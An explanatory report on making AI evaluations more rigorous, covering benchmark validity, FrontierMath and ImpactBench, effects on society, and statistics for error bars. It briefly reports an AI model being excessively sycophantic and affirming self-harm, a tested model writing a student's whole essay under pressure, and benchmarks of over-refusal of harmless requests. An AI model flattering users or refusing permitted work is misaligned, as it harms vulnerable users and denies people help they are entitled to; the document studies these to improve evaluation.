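# Making AI evaluation more rigorous and more useful for judging effects on society

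## What AI evaluations measure, and the steps between a score and a social effect

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or what effects its use has. The best-known kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark might contain a thousand medical exam questions, and the score would be the share that a system answers correctly. Other evaluations have no fixed questions, and testers may instead try to provoke a system into harmful answers or watch how people use it at work.

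*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) breaks a typical evaluation into steps. The evaluators choose a target, such as bias. They turn it into something they can observe, such as how often a system links an occupation with one gender, and measure that. Then they judge the result against some standard of what is fair or safe enough. Even when the measurement is exact, people can dispute the choice of target and the judgement of the result.

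Developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters use them to decide whether it can take over particular tasks, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several provisions. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

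### From a model's output to a change in society

The people who make these decisions usually care about more than the test. A health regulator, for example, wants to know what will happen to patients. At least four steps separate a score from that outcome: a model produces an output, a person uses it, an organisation builds it into its work, and the effects of many uses add up across a society. Weidinger and colleagues use three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) and place organisations such as hospitals mainly in the last. Treating organisations as a separate step is useful because their managers' choices can make a good model succeed or fail.

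Suppose a chatbot advises patients on their symptoms. Its developer tests the model on written medical questions and reports that it answers 95% correctly. That number can mislead because the questions may set out every relevant fact, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the model may do worse in Swahili than in English. A test of the model alone can reveal the last weakness, but only if it includes questions in Swahili.

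Suppose a patient with chest pain tells the chatbot he has heartburn and leaves out his age and the pills he takes. The model gives a sound answer to the question he asked, and he stays at home. Another patient gets correct advice and ignores it, and a third follows wrong advice because the chatbot sounds like a kindly doctor. More examination questions would not reveal these problems. Weidinger and colleagues call for tests with human participants, including some in the setting where people will use the system, and long studies for effects that take time to appear, such as isolation.

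Suppose a chain of clinics then has patients use the chatbot before they reach its telephone line. Managers decide which answers a nurse will check and how many nurses to keep. If they cut the nurses' hours because the chatbot scored 95%, they remove the people who used to catch the other 5%. The supplier might also update the model without anyone repeating the tests. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that when an AI company's system behaves worryingly, the risk depends largely on whether the company has a process for noticing and responding.

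An error too rare for one clinic to notice may harm thousands of people across a country, and clinics that use the same model will all make the same error. Waiting times may fall for patients who write well and rise for those who still need the telephone. Changes in the health service's budget and a mild flu season also affect hospital statistics, so researchers cannot determine the chatbot's effect from those statistics alone.

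Even an accurate model may leave many patients without a good outcome, as these made-up figures illustrate. Suppose the model answers 95% of properly described cases correctly, 70% of patients describe their case properly, and 80% of those who get good advice follow it. If a good outcome requires all three, about 53% of patients have one (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase that 53% to 55%, while a better intake form that gets 85% of patients to describe their case properly would increase it to 65%. Real cases are more complicated, since a nurse can correct an earlier mistake and the steps also feed back into one another. Weidinger and colleagues note that the opinions and backgrounds of the people who label training data shape the model before any patient sees it.

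*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into two levels, while Weidinger and colleagues use three. The first level is the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. Evaluators can examine it in seven categories: whether it portrays groups of people unfairly; which culture's values it reflects and what offensive material it produces; whether it works worse for some users than for others; how it handles personal data; its financial cost; its environmental impact; and the work of the people who prepare its data and screen its content.

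The other category, people and society, has five headings: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Tests without context give only "narrow insights", in the paper's words, though they can still catch behaviour that would be unacceptable in any use. Solaiman and colleagues concentrate on measurable harms. The term "downstream societal impact" is broader. It covers any change in people's lives, work, health or institutions that follows from the use of AI systems, so it would also include benefits such as the chatbot's shorter queues and earlier diagnoses.

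### FrontierMath and the limits of a high score

Most evaluations have focused on the first step. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them up to October 2023 and found that most tested the system by itself, while few looked at people using it or at wider effects. Since then, many of the tests have become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the tests no longer tell them apart.

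FrontierMath Tier 4, a recent example, is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems, each of which condenses some weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason at length and run programs before submitting code that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

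In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the test is so small that the two figures differ by less than one problem. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

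The two ends of that rise come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. When the answer key is wrong, correct answers count as failures, so the early scores may be too low. But even if a 2025 model had lost all 19 points because of the faulty problems, its corrected score would have stayed below 50%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some reason to doubt that this access inflated OpenAI's scores. It reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems the company had access to and 55% of those it did not.

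The gain in mathematical ability looks real and is very large, but it is poor evidence about effects on people. Whether pupils learn more or firms hire fewer analysts depends on steps that FrontierMath does not measure. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that most benchmarking so far has covered narrow tasks, and cites Epoch AI's own polling, in which people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task. The gap between what benchmarks measure and how AI affects people matters more as use spreads, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to data showing that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

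### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or trust. *Position* (2025) argues that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow social scientists' methods. Judging how useful a score is requires four terms from that tradition.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, one through the web application and one with Epoch AI's usual test software. The model solved six problems, or 13%, in each run. The two runs together solved eight different problems, so only four were solved both times. The total was stable and the answers to particular problems were less so, though some of the difference may come from the change of set-up. Set-up can affect scores a great deal.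 On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard test software and a near-perfect score with a custom adapter. A buyer needs both scores to see how much the result depends on the set-up.

A construct is a concept, such as reasoning or bias, that a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that concept. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that measured how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words. Some pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a worse score for knowing that Norway exports salmon. FrontierMath has a milder form of the problem because it checks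 final answers, not proofs. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but 3% on a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom required a complete proof or disproof in a language that a computer can check, allowed $300 of computing per problem, and gave no human help. These problems are harder, so the gap doesn't make Tier 4 a bad test of what it covers. But 97.6% would have been a badly wrong estimate of the model's success rate on unsolved research problems under those conditions. The model's first place in mathematics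 also didn't carry over to programming, where Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. A driving test has predictive validity if learners who do well on it have fewer crashes later. For AI, outcome data are often missing because nobody collected them, but some failures are still clear. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Bengio and colleagues report that the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. They conclude more generally that, in tests for danger, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system will do.

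### Why effects on society are hard to assess

Bengio and colleagues rate the study of downstream impact as the most direct way to learn about AI's risks, but they call the science "emerging" and the work "greatly under-emphasized in current research". *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the agenda's first edition, published a year earlier, contains nearly the same sentence about the difficulty of the task, but that sentence doesn't mention neglect.

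Researchers find the social effects of AI hard to assess for two main reasons. The effects are "diffuse and systemic", spread thinly over many people and hard to separate from other changes in an economy or a school system. Much of the work is also about the future, so it cannot yet be checked against outcomes. In addition, company usage logs leave out many people whose jobs or news AI may change. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet.

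Bengio and colleagues discuss what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma": early measures against a risk may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for clear proof may neglect the risk altogether. One response is to look for weaker signals sooner. They cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists first reported on it. That is a useful warning, but a count of posts cannot establish how many people were harmed or whether the chatbot was the cause. To answer such questions, Bengio and colleagues suggest field tests modeled on drug trials, which start small under controlled conditions and expand in stages.

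Researchers have proposed six responses to these problems, and many support several at once: define the concept first and check that a test measures it; treat an evaluation as an experiment whose results contain error; place models on a common scale; run trials with people who use the system; monitor systems after release; and build risk models that link test results to harms. They disagree about what matters most, and they are divided on four questions: whether higher scores lead to more finished work, whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use, whether anyone can trace effects on a whole society to AI, and who should evaluate and what they must disclose.

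## Defining the concept first and checking that a test measures it

Some researchers think AI evaluation goes wrong when people build a test of bias or reasoning before deciding what the word means. *Position*, by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and 19 co-authors, sets out this view at length. People dispute what such words mean, as they do with ideology or media bias. The paper recommends social-science methods that would help evaluators tell whether they disagree about a concept or have measured it badly.

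Some AI tests do not clearly define what they measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes, gave a general definition of a stereotype but relied on paid online workers, who had to fall back on their own understanding of it. Some workers might count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others might not, so it is unclear what a score on either test means. Mathematics tests have a similar problem. MATH, an older benchmark, refers to problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath focuses on AI's possible contributions to research. On some mathematics tests, scores also vary with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

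Mistakes of this kind can have legal consequences. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If the benchmarks don't measure that risk, a dangerous model could end up in the class with fewer obligations.

### Four levels, from an idea to a number

*Position* adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

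The background concept of bias, for example, is everything people mean by the word, which is more than any single test could cover. It might include a hiring tool that prefers men, a voice assistant that misunderstands Scottish accents and a chatbot that insults disabled people.

To get a systematised concept, evaluators narrow the idea to an explicit definition and connect it to things they can observe. They might choose text that demeans social groups, and limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research in sociolinguistics and social psychology to list language patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The score is the total number of times these patterns occur in a response. A response that called older workers "dinosaurs" in one sentence and "dead wood" in another would score 2. Because all of this is written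 down, a disability charity or a policymaker can argue about the definition without reading code.

The measurement instruments are what evaluators use to count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to experience them, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. Whoever does the counting needs written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the evaluators need to run pilot studies to find where the guidelines are ambiguous. A trained classifier could also do the counting.

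The measurements are the numbers evaluators get by applying the instruments to actual responses, and they depend heavily on which responses are used. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, therefore ask evaluators to specify four things: an amount, a concept, the instances they examine and the population those instances come from. Their example is an imaginary search chatbot whose makers want to know how common stereotyping is in typical use. If the makers sample from red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, they will vastly overestimate its frequency. They also have to decide whether an instance is a response alone or includes the user's question, because "yes, most of them are" may be harmless or offensive depending on the question.

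The framework is most useful when something is wrong, because it separates problems that can't be told apart from the final score alone. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, or disabled people might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". Both complaints concern the systematised concept, and better annotators would not fix either. *Position* also describes a bug its authors encountered in industry, which left one of the counts out of the total. That was a fault in the instrument, so the definition did not need to change.

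These checks are still needed when every system is given the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing red-teaming results, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, a classifier trained on English insults would give a low insult score to a model that mostly answers in Swahili, even if its answers were insulting.

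### What 445 benchmarks reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how much of this work benchmark designers do. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened out off-topic papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about its concept, tasks, scoring and conclusions.

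About 78% of the papers defined the concept they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts with many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the test measured the concept, and that count is generous because it includes papers whose designers merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. When comparing models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

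These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, so it is better evidence about academic practice up to 2024 than about the tests companies now cite when they launch a model.

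Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each:

- Define the concept, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep other skills from affecting the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured answer format, so a model could know the answer and still fail.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task. AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers, and success on it would not predict how a model handles larger ones.
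- When reusing an older dataset, say so and report its weaknesses.
- Check whether the questions have leaked into training data, and keep some back.
- Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
- Study the errors to see whether models fail for the reason the test is about.
- Explain why the test supports the conclusions drawn from it.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics. Its designers described where the difficulty came from and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. However, models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same type, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues are more cautious about using GSM8K as evidence of general logical reasoning, because its problems also test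 reading comprehension.

### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

A paper can give good reasons for a test that doesn't work, so it also helps to look at the scores. Convergent validity is the degree to which a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity is the degree to which they differ from those from tests of other concepts. A new bathroom scale should show about the same weights as a doctor's scale, but it should not rank people exactly as a tape measure does, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

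Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using answers from 53 models. Hardly any of these benchmarks had been checked this way before, so there was no trusted measure to compare them against. The researchers therefore grouped benchmarks whose designers described similar concepts and compared the groups. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the middle-ranked one, and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the model rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

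Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that looked safe on one test could look unsafe on another with the same label. Desai and colleagues argue that a concept like bias may have several parts that have little to do with each other, so these results don't prove that the tests are bad. Doctors find the Apgar score for newborns useful even though it adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. But a buyer who sees one bias score can't assume that it is a good guide to other kinds of bias.

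The capability tests had the opposite problem, because rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. Only summarisation produced different rankings. Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. They tested whether giving each model a separate ability for each of two benchmarks predicted its answers better than giving it one ability for both. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate abilities improved prediction by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and 0.016 for two reasoning tests. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities in these tests, the mixed pairs should have gained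 more.

The method can detect a difference between two concepts when there is one. Researchers created tests of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, because tests of refusal rewarded models for being too cautious. Models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other. Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts.

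Some of the agreement between tests came from their design. A test of gender bias agreed more with the racial-bias version of the same test than with a different test of gender bias. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Tests that use another language model to grade free-form answers mostly grouped together, separate from the other tests.

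When companies release a model, the only bias result they report is often its accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered from the text. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

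This doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures only reasoning. General ability raises scores on many tests at once, and the analysis did not remove its effect. More capable models might also be less biased. However, a company can't tell from a rise in BBQ accuracy whether its model has become fairer or just better at reading the question. Reporting a second test that measures bias differently would help, as would reporting BBQ's separate bias score, which companies do less often.

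### Does ImpactBench measure impact on people?

Most of the tests so far concern what a model knows or says. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to what happens to a model's users. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, gathered 26 benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, learning, law and privacy, some from existing projects and some submitted by experts for this one, and produced 809 metrics from them. A model passes 460 of these by showing a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to think through a decision, and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one, such as excessive flattery.

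A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, for 4,854 scenarios in total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns and was told to try to bring about a failure. Ten models were tested on every scenario, producing 48,540 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour had occurred in each. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5, this time as the tested model, first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called the draft "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations.

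Overall, the models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did best on privacy and security (80.6% and 72.8%) and worst on learning and skill development (45.9% and 16.3%). Pass rates varied much more between models for avoiding harm (from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra) than for being helpful (from 59.2% to 75.1%).

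Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample covering 18 of the metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, a score of 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This agreement is respectable, but it shows only that the judge applied the criteria much as people would. The experts were less sure about the criteria and examples. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations properly tested a metric, they said yes 20 times, were unsure 10 times and said no 3 times. They disagreed with one another most about a metric on helping users learn step by step, and learning is the area with the most alarming scores.

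Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models being judged. It came second on both helpful and harmful behaviour, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same company. Both may well deserve their places, but a second judge from a different company would make the ranking more convincing. On one set of metrics, about intruding on users' planning, all ten models had a pass rate of exactly zero for avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit that rubric before attributing the result to the models.

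The results also can't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The team's own experts rated 86 sampled conversations and found that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them. This is the sampling problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the same warning about their own failure rates.

ImpactBench measures model behaviour under pressure. In its discussion of limitations, the paper describes the metrics as behavioural proxies and notes that passing a metric for supporting users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. Likewise, simulated conversations can't show whether real students who get essays from a model learn less. There is some reason to expect that they do, since the paper cites research in which unguided reliance on AI reduced learning. But it would take a trial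 with students to find out how much more they learn with a model that passes 60% of the learning metrics than with one that passes 40%.

The test grades what a model writes to another language model, but its name and public website make this easy to forget. The site presents the results as an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall for a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. Luna gets an F under "Promotes Learning & Skill Development", which a parent could reasonably take as a finding about children.

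ImpactBench is still useful to developers, who can change how a model responds to a student far more easily than they can run a school trial. It also follows much of the advice in *Position*. Clinicians and teachers can propose metrics without knowing how to build a benchmark, and anyone can look up the criteria behind a score and dispute them.

### Is the work too slow, and can anyone agree on the concepts?

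Defining and validating a concept takes time, and AI changes quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months, so a long validation study could easily finish after its test had become useless. Many evaluators feel that current tests are flawed but work well enough. *Position* argues that this standard is too low now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Evaluators who already think about their assumptions would mostly have to write them down. The paper agrees that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work, but adds that any other way of changing them would too.

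Checking whether existing benchmarks cover a particular use is getting faster. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a description of what someone wants to use a model for and finds relevant questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, in about five seconds on average. The tool found far fewer questions for programming in Go, a less common language, than for programming in Python, so a company that writes software in Go may learn little from a high "programming" score. The tool was less precise for specific everyday uses, such as winter gardening tips, than for broad subjects, and people still have to decide what a concept should include.

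Checking convergent and discriminant validity takes a lot of computing the first time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics chips. They have published their models' answers and scores, though, so the designer of a new bias test could run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with fairly little computing. A good definition can also remain useful after models saturate a test, because the designers can write harder questions for the same concept.

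The harder objection is that people will never agree on what bias or harm means. *Position* accepts that they may not, and argues that this is a reason to write the definition down. Otherwise, whoever writes the questions or labels the answers decides what the term means without anyone noticing. A written definition lets two groups that disagree each measure their own version, and readers can see why the results differ. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a regulator which version to use. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't help with choosing what to measure or deciding what to do about the result.

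Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to avoid some of these disputes. In their view, validity belongs to a claim based on a test, so the same score can support one claim but not another. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer more questions like these. It is weaker evidence about other specialised sciences or other kinds of question, and much weaker evidence of general reasoning. While *Position* starts from a concept and works towards a test, Salaudeen and colleagues are willing to start from an existing test and ask which claims it can support.

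They also argue that a test can be useful even if nobody agrees on the concept behind it. If scores on mathematics olympiad problems reliably predict how well models answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, a textbook publisher can use the scores to make that prediction without defining "mathematical reasoning". The publisher would still need to check the prediction against models' answers to textbook questions. To claim that students learn more, it would also need results from students.

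## Treating an evaluation as an experiment with error

Even a test of the right concept gives a different score when someone changes the questions or runs it again. Some researchers therefore think AI evaluations first need to be run like experiments, which means reporting how uncertain a result is and planning a test large enough to answer the question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for doing this. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, objects to highlighting the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

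Two government bodies have published similar work. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method from the UK AI Security Institute, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* in 2026. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) discusses safety tests from a biochemist's perspective. The two questions that Batalis's graduate school journal club asked of every paper suit AI tests just as well: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support?

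One reason to start here is that it takes little extra work, since evaluators already have the results for each question and the formulas are standard. Evaluators also don't have to agree on disputed terms first. Two groups that define bias differently can still agree on whether two scores differ by more than chance. Yet Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers include such checks. Error bars matter a lot to a buyer choosing between two models that are two points apart, though they hardly matter for a change as large as the recent rise on FrontierMath Tier 4.

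### Five sources of error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and a different set on the same subject would give a different score. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population, as a pollster treats the voters in a survey. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the difference in generalized accuracy remains uncertain. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that aren't on the benchmark.

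Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging several runs per question reduces this error. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

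Some evaluators try to remove the randomness in a model's answers by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls it. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Its average scores then differ more from question to question, which in Miller's example triples the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

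A model's score also depends on how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, gave seven small open models eight sets of fairly simple questions, with 20 rewordings of each question. A model's average over the rewordings differed from its score on the original wording by up to 15 points, and whether it was higher or lower varied by model and task. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger one with the original wording but lower with the rewordings. A brief check on GPT-4.1, a larger but now old OpenAI model, and its smaller version found differences of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger ones on GPQA's science questions. These differences may not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because the same people usually write all the questions in a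 similar style.

Another language model often judges the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute notes studies in which such judges gave higher marks to models from their own family, to longer answers and to certain styles. Running the judge again would not reveal these biases. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo point out that a judge can favour an answer because of its position, so consistently that an analysis of reliability misses it. The Institute proposes a statistical model that estimates the judge's quality and the tested models' performance together.

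Finally, scores depend on the tools and computing that evaluators give a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a question before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79% of the questions right at low effort and 92% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Neon got about 97% at both. The gap between the two models was more than three times as large at low effort as at their highest settings.

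Asking more questions reduces the error from the choice of questions and from randomness between runs, but not the error from a biased judge or a set-up that suits one model better than another. The formulas that follow leave out these last two sources of error.

### Is 82% better than 80%?

The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score would typically vary if evaluators drew a new set of questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the formula is:

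SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.

Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 80% on 500 questions. Their standard errors are about 1.7 and 1.8 points. If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

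SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This comes to about 2.5 points. The 95% interval on A's two-point lead therefore runs from about −2.9 to +6.9 points, so B could easily be the better model.

But A and B answered the same questions, and a hard set of questions would have lowered both scores. Comparing the models question by question removes much of this shared luck. If r is the correlation between their scores on the same question, the formula becomes:

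SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points and the interval narrows to about −0.7 to +4.7, a little over half its previous width, without any further testing. The models would then disagree on about 46 of the 500 questions, with only A right on 28 and only B right on 18. The interval still includes zero, so the buyer can't rule out that A is no better than B.

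Evaluators can work out in advance how many questions they need. They choose a power, which is the probability that the test will find a statistically significant difference if there really is one of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the difference the evaluators want to detect and v is the variance of the question-by-question difference, about 0.092 in the example. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,800 questions, or about 6,000 if the evaluators ignore the pairing. With 500 questions, the smallest difference they could detect with 80% power is about 3.8 points. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference in a similar case takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

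### Grouped questions and small tests

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate the same problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about it contain less information than ten questions about ten passages. The clustered standard error allows for this:

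SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

In this formula, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Using real results from an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the sum raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

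Such corrections can change which model a buyer chooses. In Miller's invented example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three tests. After pairing the models' results on each question and allowing for groups of related questions, the only difference too large to attribute to chance is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly the ordinary 95% interval can fail. A small mathematics model answered school problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

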